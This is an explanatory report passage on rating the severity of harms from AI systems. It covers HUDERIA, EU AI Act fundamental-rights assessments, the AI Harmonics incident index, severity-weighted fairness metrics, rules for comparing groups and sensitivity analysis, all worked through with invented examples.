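Human-rights assessments break severity down into three parts instead of relying on one overall impression: how serious the harm is, how far it extends and whether it can be put right. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) calls these scale, scope and reversibility, and follows the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, among other texts. (The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union.) The probability of the harm is a separate variable.

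HUDERIA begins with a description of the AI system and the people it may affect. A team with technical and non-technical members examines risk factors, such as a history of discrimination in the sector, and maps the possible effects on human rights. It then makes an initial assessment of each effect's scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The result indicates how much further assessment and mitigation the system needs.

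For the interview software, considering scale, scope and reversibility separately can point to a remedy that a single score of 8 would not suggest. The scale of the harm is considerable because an applicant may miss out on a job. The scope depends on how many speakers of the dialect apply and how many years the company uses the software. Reversibility depends largely on the company. It can correct most errors in time if it keeps the recordings and lets applicants check their transcripts before anyone decides whom to hire, but an apology after it has hired someone else doesn't give the applicant that job.

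Scale covers the size of a loss and reversibility covers the chance of recovery, two of the parts of severity described at the beginning. Duration comes under scope, which includes the time frame of the effects. The accumulation of small losses has no heading of its own, so an assessor could easily miss it.

Scope also covers the number of people affected and their vulnerability, so "severity" here is broader than how badly one person suffers. A minor harm to a million people and a grave harm to ten could both count as severe. This broader measure is useful to a government or a company's board, but a team that later multiplies the rating by the number of people affected would count that number twice.

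HUDERIA's users can decide how to carry out these steps. An earlier draft of the method described a mechanism combining scale, scope and likelihood to show how much further work was needed. The adopted text adds reversibility and says the variables may help to "index" the risk level. A user who rates each variable from 1 to 5 and multiplies the ratings would have the same problem with arbitrary labels, but with four ratings instead of two or three.

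Written descriptions can make such ratings more consistent. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* has five levels, from insignificant to severe, and one row covers the accessibility and inclusivity of government services. At the lowest level, people suffer brief inconvenience from technical problems but face no barriers. At the next, some people have difficulties, and the effects are limited and reversible. These descriptions suit quality-of-service harms much better than the engineering scale. But each level combines size, extent and reversibility, so an assessor still has to choose which matters most when, for example, a harm is permanent but affects only a few people.

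Perceived severity affects the score mainly through the rating of scale, because someone must judge how serious it is to be turned down for a job or misunderstood by a public service. HUDERIA provides for consulting the people affected, to learn about possible harms and check the team's assumptions, but only "as appropriate". A team that skips this consultation relies on its own guesses, as the AI teams in the earlier workshops did.

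### The legal position in late 2026

HUDERIA is not legally binding. Countries that have joined the Council of Europe's treaty on AI can use it, adapt it or choose another method, as long as they meet the treaty's requirements for managing risk. The Council's Committee of Ministers approved the method in February 2025 and the supporting resources for its first stage in February 2026, according to the Council's *HUDERIA* page.

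The EU AI Act's *Article 27* requires certain organisations to assess the effects of a high-risk AI system on fundamental rights before they start using it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and a few others, such as lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness. According to the amended text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must send the results to a supervisory authority using a template that the EU's AI Office has to develop.

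However, this duty does not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the category of systems that Article 27 covers. Even then, an ordinary private employer that used the interview software would not have to carry out an assessment, though a public university would.

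The AI Act requires organisations to identify the groups at risk and the specific harms they may suffer, but it has no scale for rating severity. The official template could include one or let each organisation use its own. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposes key elements for a model template. If the official template had separate entries for scale, scope and reversibility, authorities could at least see why two organisations had rated similar systems differently.

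### An index from past incidents

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) starts from harms that people have reported, whereas in the other methods people imagine harms that may occur. It uses the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI. In March and April 2024, experts recorded who was affected in each incident and what kind of harm occurred or could have occurred. Their 816 annotations cover nine groups of people and nine kinds of harm.

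Severity comes from a ranking of the groups. From least to most severe, the order is artists and content creators, subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government, and the general public. The researchers stress that this order is only an example and that users of the method can replace it.

The calculation resembles that of the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality that economists derive from the area under a Lorenz curve. A Lorenz curve orders people from poorest to richest and shows what share of all income the poorest 10%, 20% and so on receive. AI Harmonics orders the annotations for one kind of harm by the rank of the group affected. The horizontal axis of its curve shows the cumulative share of annotations, and the height is the group's rank divided by the number of groups. The index, AIH, is the area under this curve.

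With three groups, suppose that 20% of the annotations for some harm concern the lowest-ranked group, 30% the middle one and 50% the highest. The curve goes from (0, 0) through (0.2, 1/3) and (0.5, 2/3) to (1, 1), and the area under it is

0.2 × 1/6 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 5/6 = 0.60

where each share is multiplied by the average height of the curve over that stretch. For any number of groups M, the sum simplifies to

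AIH = (average rank − ½) / M

In the example, the average rank is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.3, and (2.3 − 0.5)/3 is again 0.60. So the index is the average rank of the groups affected, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A harm that fell entirely on the lowest-ranked group would get the lowest possible score, so it is misleading to describe the index as a measure of how concentrated harm is, as Vei and colleagues do.

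The table gives their results. Its last two columns show the lowest and highest values each kind of harm could have under any order of the groups.

| Kind of harm | AIH | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Psychological | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Emotional and psychological | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
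| Societal and cultural | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Reputational | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

Political and economic harms rank first because most of them fall on the public and on government, the two groups ranked highest in the chosen order. Reversing this order changes each score to 1 − AIH. Political and economic harms would then rank last with 0.15, and financial harms would rank first with 0.49. Perceived severity enters the scores through the ranking of groups, which heavily affects the ranking of harms.

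Vei and colleagues tested how robust their results were by swapping neighbouring groups in the order up to five times. The ranking of harms hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.97 or higher. But reversing an order of nine groups takes 36 such swaps, so the test covers only small disagreements. Two people who disagree only about whether harm to a vulnerable person is worse than harm to the government are one swap apart, but someone who would put the general public near the bottom, because each member usually loses little, is many more swaps away.

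### What the index avoids and what it gives up

AI Harmonics avoids the relabelling problem because it uses only each group's position. Every index would be the same whether the nine groups were numbered from 1 to 9 or scored 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256. It also has no occurrence rating to multiply severity by.

But averaging ranks treats the steps between them as equal. With three groups again, suppose half the annotations for one kind of harm concern the lowest group and half the highest, while all the annotations for another kind concern the middle group. Both kinds have an average rank of 2 and an index of 0.5. If harm to the highest group is far worse than harm to the middle one, the first kind should be scored as more severe, but the index can't show this. Fixing every step at one makes the method's results repeatable, but not necessarily right.

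The index also ranks the people affected, not what happened to them. A wrong song and a wrongful arrest count the same if the people affected are classed as "users" in both cases. It therefore leaves out most of what severity means, including how much a person loses and whether they recover. Vei and colleagues say their method also works with datasets that rate the severity of each incident directly, such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Those ratings would be a closer measure of severity, although they are also judgements.

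Because the index uses shares rather than incident counts, a kind of harm with ten reports could outrank one with a thousand. Human rights and civil liberties had the highest counts in the dataset, including 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users, yet ranked joint sixth.

A more serious limitation of the data is that an incident has to become known before anyone can annotate it. Journalism professionals curate the repository, according to *AI Mismatches*, which also drew on it. A wrongful arrest can make the news, but an applicant whose interview was garbled may never find out, and few reporters would write about a grandmother's misdialled calls. Most quality-of-service harms will therefore be missing, and those that affect small groups are probably the least likely to appear.

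An invented example shows how this can distort the index. Suppose one kind of harm falls equally often on workers (rank 5) and on the general public (rank 9), so the average rank is 7 and the index is 0.72. If half of the harms to the public are reported but only one in 20 of the harms to workers, the average rank in the data rises to 8.6 and the index to 0.90. Vei and colleagues also deleted up to 80% of the annotations at random, and the highest and lowest kinds of harm kept their places. However, random deletion doesn't reproduce this bias, because it removes reports about workers and the public at the same rate.

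The index is thus more useful to a regulator comparing broad kinds of harm than to a product team. The company with the interview software could not use it to compare speakers of two dialects, because both groups would probably fall under "users" or "vulnerable groups".

### Do different raters give the same scores?

A scoring method is of little use if different teams get different results from it, but there is limited evidence on whether they do. Vei and colleagues cite research on the AI Incident Database, whose editors often gave the same incident different severity ratings, partly because information was incomplete. In Vei and colleagues' own dataset, one or more experts independently annotated each incident. The robustness tests varied the severity order and the amount of data, but did not compare the annotators with one another.

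In Broccia and colleagues' method, analysts discuss their differences until they reach a consensus. *AI Mismatches* also used discussion to resolve disagreements over how to label its cases, and its own team then tried the finished grids on six case studies. Discussion can correct misunderstandings, but the final rating doesn't show how far apart people were, who gave way, or whether a different group would have reached the same conclusion.

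A simple test would be to have two teams rate the same disparities without talking to each other. Their agreement should be compared with what chance alone would produce, which Cohen's kappa does:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the teams place 20 disparities on a four-level scale and agree on 12 of them, or 60%. If each team uses all four levels equally often, they would agree on 25% by chance, so κ = (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.47, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. This version of κ counts a disagreement between "low" and "moderate" the same as one between "low" and "critical". A weighted version gives partial credit when the two ratings are close, but someone has to choose the weights, which means deciding again how far apart the levels are.

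## How should severity be combined with error rates and the number of people affected?

Which harm to repair first depends on how severe it is, how often the system fails, and how many people it fails, so two people who agree on severity can still disagree about priorities. To take all three into account, a team has to convert each group's errors into an amount of harm, then compare groups that differ in both harm and size.

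### Weighting errors by severity

Many AI systems make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to refer a patient for a scan. Four things can then happen, since the patient is either ill or healthy and the system either refers them or does not. A severity-weighted metric gives each of these outcomes a value for the patient, called its utility, which is negative if the outcome is harmful. The expected utility of group g is

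EU_g = Σ_y Σ_d u_g(y, d) × P(y, d | g)

where y is the true state (1 for ill, 0 for healthy) and d is the decision (1 for a referral, 0 for none). P(y, d | g) is the share of the group with that combination, and u_g(y, d) is its utility for a member of the group.

Suppose a missed illness has a utility of −10, a needless referral −1, and a correct decision 0. The system makes 110 errors among 1,000 patients in each of two groups. In group a, it misses 20 ill patients and needlessly refers 90 healthy ones, so the expected utility per patient is −10 × 0.020 − 1 × 0.090 = −0.29. In group b, it misses 10 and needlessly refers 100, which gives −0.20. Both groups have an error rate of 11%, but group a suffers 45% more harm.

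The usual fairness metrics are special cases of this formula, as Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) showed in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*. Each metric counts one thing and compares it across groups, using only a particular part of each group.

| Fairness criterion | What it counts | Among whom |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Positive decisions | Everyone |
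| Equal false negative rates | Wrong negative decisions | People whose true state is positive |
| Equal false positive rates | Wrong positive decisions | People whose true state is negative |
| Predictive parity | Positive true states | People who got a positive decision |

Using the false negative rate amounts to giving each missed illness a utility of −1 and each correct referral a utility of 0, and leaving out healthy patients. The expected utility is then the negative of the share of ill patients whom the system missed. A missed tumour that would have killed the patient within a year therefore counts the same as one that would never have caused symptoms.

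Leaving out false positives can be reasonable. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) cites a suggestion that false negatives may be by far the most harmful errors in medical diagnosis, although this depends on the disease and on what doctors do to limit the harm from false positives.

Restricting the comparison to ill patients is also a value judgement. Suppose the system misses 10% of ill patients in both groups. If 20% of one group and 5% of the other are ill, it misses 20 people per 1,000 in the first group and 5 per 1,000 in the second. Baumann and colleagues treat such a restriction as an assumption about who has a moral claim to the benefit. A bank that equalises approval rates among men and women who would repay a loan assumes that only those people have a claim to one, and that a loan is worth the same to all of them.

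Baumann and colleagues also point out that multiplying all the utilities by the same number does not change whether they are equal across groups. Severity therefore has no effect on an equality test that counts one kind of error and weights it the same in every group. A music player and a medical dictation tool with the same error rates in each group would both pass or both fail. Severity affects the result only if the metric counts several kinds of error or if the same error harms one group more.

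Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, give each group its own utilities. They argue that a wrongful rejection by an employer or lender may do more harm to people who have fewer alternatives. Their metric therefore includes differences in harm per error, which can exist even when error rates are equal.

A metric that ignores severity can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary cancer drug that cures everyone but gives some patients bad side effects, more often in a minority group. They measure utility in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is a lost year of full health. Over the next year, an untreated patient incurs 0.4 DALYs, a cured patient with side effects incurs 0.8, and a cured patient without them incurs none.

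A patient with probability p of avoiding side effects expects to lose 0.8 × (1 − p) DALYs with the drug and 0.4 without it, so the drug is worth taking only if p is above 0.5. A hospital that treats exactly the patients above that threshold will treat a smaller share of the minority. To reach statistical parity, it could treat more minority patients, but the extra patients would have a p below 0.5. Someone with a p of 0.3, for example, would expect to lose 0.56 DALYs with the drug, which is more than they would lose without it. The hospital could also reach parity by withholding the drug from majority patients who would benefit, but that would help nobody in the minority.

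### Rules for comparing groups

Once each group has an expected utility, a team needs a rule for choosing between policies. Under equality, the best policy is the one with the smallest gap between the groups. Under max-min, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, it is the policy that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, even if a gap remains. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the worse-off group but still counts the other one. In Baumann and colleagues' version, the team maximises

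k × EU_worse-off + EU_better-off

with k greater than 1. As k grows, the rule approaches max-min.

The three rules can lead to three different choices. The table uses invented amounts of harm per person, so lower numbers are better.

| Plan | Harm in group a | Harm in group b | Gap | Worst-off group | 2 × worse-off + better-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Q | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
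| R | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A team that follows equality would choose P, one that follows max-min would choose Q, and a prioritarian team with k = 2 would choose R. If k were above 3, the prioritarian team would choose Q instead.

Plan P is hard to defend, because both groups would suffer less under either of the other plans. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. One answer is to require that no group end up worse off, as in the principle of "fairness without harm" in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026). In a simulation by Ionescu and colleagues, a gap narrowed mostly because more cases were missed in the minority group. They advise practitioners to examine each group's error rates as well as the gap.

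The choice of rule can also greatly affect the organisation that uses the system. Gupta and colleagues compared lending policies on a standard set of German loan records. Under max-min, policies with a separate cut-off for each group could keep about 98% of the bank's maximum expected profit. Closing the gap completely reduced expected profit to below 75% of the maximum. The researchers recommend showing everyone involved the available trade-offs before anyone commits to a rule.

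More realistic severity weights do not make equality safer, and can make levelling down worse. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) proved that all policies with the best trade-offs between fairness and the decision-maker's interests use a cut-off for each group, applied to the probability p that a person's true state is positive. In a simulation with equality as the fairness rule, most of these policies accepted people in one group only if they were below the cut-off, rather than above it as one would expect.

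The utilities in that simulation could describe a treatment that greatly helps ill patients (+1) and harms healthy ones (−1). The decision-maker gains 1 from treating an ill patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one. Refusing a patient who is certainly ill reduces the group's benefit by 1 and the decision-maker's by 1. Refusing a patient with a 0.6 probability of being ill reduces the group's benefit by only 0.2 and the decision-maker's by 0.4, so the decision-maker loses 2 for each unit taken from the group. To shrink a better-off group's advantage with the smallest loss, the decision-maker would therefore turn away the patients who need the treatment most. This did not happen when Wilms and Heitz used utilities that only counted positive decisions.

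Max-min and equality sometimes lead to the same allocation. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, consider cases where the number of places, such as follow-up appointments, is fixed. If more appointments always reduce a group's harm, minimising the harm to the worst-off group leads to equal harm, because as long as another group is better off, moving some of its appointments to the worst-off group reduces the worst-off group's harm. A fixed repair budget works similarly if engineers can divide their time freely and make progress for every group. Often they can't, because a repair has no effect until it is finished and released.

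### Two groups and one repair

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a voice assistant fails members of groups A and B more often than other users, and the team can repair only one of these disparities this month. Group B's severity weight of 3 means that a failure is three times as bad for a member of group B as for a member of group A, so the team can't simply take the weight from an ordinal rating scale, which only ranks severity.

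| | Group A | Group B | Which comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 5,000 | |
| Extra failures per user per month | 2 | 10 | |
| Severity weight | 1 | 3 | |
| Total harm | 200,000 | 150,000 | A |
| Harm per person | 2 | 30 | B |
| Total harm, with B counted double | 200,000 | 300,000 | B |

Ranking the groups by total harm puts A first, but each member of B suffers 15 times as much, so ranking by harm per person puts B first. Doubling B's total because its members are worse off, which applies a prioritarian rule to totals, also puts B first. Baumann and colleagues' formula uses group averages, so each group counts equally regardless of size, and B would come first even without extra weight.

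The same choice arises in research on where to build a shared facility. *Minimizing Inequity in Facility Location Games* (2026) distinguishes minimising the largest total cost to any group from minimising the largest average cost to any group.

Even a team that cares only about the total can't be sure that A comes first. B's total is 50,000 failures (5,000 × 10) multiplied by its severity weight, so B would come first if the team's perception of its severity rose from 3 to just over 4.

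### Does multiplying by group size favour majorities?

Madaio and colleagues made this criticism of the practitioners who proposed multiplying harm by group size, and the example supports it. Each of B's 5,000 members would have to suffer 40 units of harm a month for B's total to match A's. In a group of 500, each member would have to suffer 400. The smaller the group, the more each member must suffer before the group reaches the top of the list.

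The usual way of training a model has the same bias. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) explains that minimising the average error is equivalent to weighting each group's error by its share of the training data. If the training data included groups A and B in proportion to their users, A's error would have a weight of 95% and B's a weight of 5%. This weighting may be one reason the system fails B so often, and a team that ranks repairs by total harm would apply the same weighting again.

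Totals also depend on how the team divides people into groups. If it split B into five age bands of 1,000 people, each band would have a total of 30,000 and rank far below A, even though nobody's experience had changed and harm per person was still 30. A team can avoid this problem by adding up the harm to everyone a repair would help, across all groups.

But a good reply to the charge is that numbers matter because every person in the larger group counts too. If the team repairs B first, 200,000 units of harm remain that month, compared with 150,000 if it repairs A first. People bear the extra 50,000 units, even if each of them loses little.

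Ranking groups strictly by harm per person ignores how many people are affected. If ten users in a group C each suffer 31 units of harm, their total is only 310, but a team using this ranking would fix the system for C first and leave 350,000 units in place. Averages can also hide differences within a group, as Baumann and colleagues acknowledge. B's average of 30 could mean that everyone suffers 30 units, or that a tenth of its members suffer 300 and the rest none.

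Prioritarian totals avoid both extremes. If harm to groups worse off than A counts double, B comes first with 300,000 and C comes last with 620. To put C ahead of A, the team would have to count harm to C's members about 645 times as heavily as harm to A's. Few people would accept that factor, but many would accept a factor of two. The factor is a value judgement, and the team should record it separately from the severity weight. Otherwise the team may count B's disadvantage twice, first by raising its severity weight and then by doubling its total.

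Putting a small group first may also involve a smaller trade-off than people fear. In Goethals and colleagues' setting, where the number of positive decisions is fixed, making harm equal between groups can't lower accuracy by more than the smallest group's share of the population, which is under five percentage points for a group the size of B. The result concerns decisions such as who gets an appointment, so it doesn't carry over directly to repairs, but the reason behind it, that a small group can't absorb many resources, is general.

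The ranking should also account for how much harm a repair would prevent. If a month's work would remove 90% of B's extra failures but only 20% of A's, it would prevent 135,000 units of harm in B and 40,000 in A. B would then rank first even by the plain total. Ranking this way can also disadvantage small groups, since engineers often have less data for them and may make slower progress.

### Prevalence, severity and distribution

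In 2025, Truong and colleagues proposed a broader approach for generative AI, which has too many possible uses to test them all. They argue that people deciding which fairness problems to measure should consider at least three things: how often each harm or benefit occurs in practice, how severely it affects people, and how the effects are distributed across populations. For a medical system, this might mean prioritizing biases that lead to misdiagnosis in under-served communities over differences in the style of the system's answers.

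The priorities also help a team decide whether to study a few critical problems in depth or cover many problems of similar concern more lightly. Truong and colleagues want designers to set thresholds above which a harm is serious enough to matter in a particular setting. For example, a chatbot that produces offensive content 1% of the time might be acceptable as a general assistant but not as mental-health support. These thresholds resemble sufficientarianism, another rule that Baumann and colleagues describe, under which every group must reach a minimum level of utility and gaps above that level are acceptable.

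Considering distribution separately is better than multiplying harm by group size, because a total does not show who bears the harm. But Truong and colleagues give no formula for combining their three factors, so two teams could follow the proposal carefully and still rank the same groups in opposite orders. In the voice-assistant example, one team could put group A first because it has more failures (200,000 against 50,000), and the other could put group B first because its failures are more severe and its burden per person is heavier.

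A formula would not settle this disagreement, because it would only build in one answer to a question of values. A team that follows the proposal should at least write down why it gave one factor more weight than the others.

### Where the weights can come from

Weights based on measured losses, such as time or money, are the easiest to check. If a failure delays members of group A by 10 seconds and members of group B by 30 seconds, B's failures get three times the weight of A's. But different measures of the same harm can give different weights, as the number of edits and the price did in the translation study. Measuring harm in money can also build existing inequality into the weights. If a team values lost time at people's wages, an hour counts four times as much for someone who earns $60 an hour as for someone who earns $15.

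Stated preferences can cover losses that have no obvious price. A researcher could ask people how many failures of one kind would be as bad as one failure of another, which gives a ratio that a team can use as a multiplier. People may find such questions hard, and their answers depend on who they are. In the study of low back pain, the condition was about 37% worse by the public's values than by patients' values. A difference of that size would raise B's weight from 3 to 4.1 and put B first.

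Teams can also ask experts or the people affected. Truong and colleagues recommend drawing on both, along with empirical data, because affected groups may judge severity differently from outside observers. They would rather use those groups' own perspectives than hidden assumptions about them.

All of these sources still require judgement. Goethals and colleagues call assigning a cost to an action "inherently a political action", and note that costs often reflect the beliefs of data scientists and other professionals as much as the raw data. Researchers often choose the weights in their experiments for illustration. Gupta and colleagues say their values are not meant as moral recommendations. The DALY figures in the cancer example are also assumptions, so a team that copies weights from a published example is not using measurements.

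### Showing when the ranking changes

Any single weight is open to dispute, so a team should show the range of weights over which its ranking holds. This is a simple form of sensitivity analysis, which means changing a calculation's inputs to see whether the result changes. For the voice assistant, A's total stays at 200,000 and the results are as follows.

| B's severity weight | B's total | First on the plain total | First if B counts double |
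|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | A | A |
| 2 | 100,000 | A | Tie |
| 3 | 150,000 | A | B |
| 4 | 200,000 | Tie | B |
| 5 | 250,000 | B | B |

Reporting the threshold ("A comes first if a failure is less than four times as bad for B as for A") is more useful than reporting only the scores ("A scores 200,000 and B scores 150,000"). Readers can see how much the order depends on the severity weight and apply their own view of it. If every plausible estimate of the weight lies between 2.5 and 3.5, the plain total favours A throughout. If the estimates run from 2.5 to 6, the plain total favours A below four and B above it, but a team that counts B double would put B first across the whole range.

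The break-even point also makes severity easier to judge, because the team only needs to know whether B's weight is above 4, not whether it is 3.2 or 3.7. Instead of asking for an exact ratio, the team could describe both kinds of failure to people who have experienced them and ask whether four of A's failures would be better or worse than one of B's.

Other uncertain numbers can change the order too. A company may not know how many of its users speak a particular dialect. If B has 4,000 members instead of 5,000, the break-even weight rises to 5, and if it has 8,000, the weight falls to 2.5. The team should vary group size and error rates along with severity.

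The same method works for individual decisions. In the cancer example, let s be the harm from side effects in DALYs. The drug is then worth taking if

p > 1 − 0.4 / s

The threshold is 0.5 when s = 0.8 and one third when s = 0.6. For a patient with a 40% chance of avoiding side effects, treatment would be harmful on average in the first case and beneficial in the second. A fairly small change in the severity of side effects could therefore determine whether treating more minority patients to achieve statistical parity is harmful or beneficial.

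When the list of disparities is long, the team can recalculate the ranking for many plausible combinations of weights. If it has the budget for ten repairs, it can fix the disparities that rank in the top ten under every combination and postpone those that never do. It should spend its limited money for direct measurement on the rest, where a better estimate could change the decision.

The range has to include weights chosen by people who experience the failures. Five developers who have never had trouble with a voice assistant may all choose a weight between 1 and 2, which would make A's lead look secure even though members of B might choose 6.

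A ranking may also stop holding after a system has been in use for some time, because the system's decisions change people's circumstances. A loan can pay for training that leads to a better job, or it can become a debt that the borrower can't repay. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, modelled such effects using credit-score data. In some scenarios, a lender that gave fairness only a small weight did worse in the long run than one that gave it more, and also treated its applicants less fairly. In others, the lender's results improved because applicants had become less creditworthy and their defaults were easier to predict.
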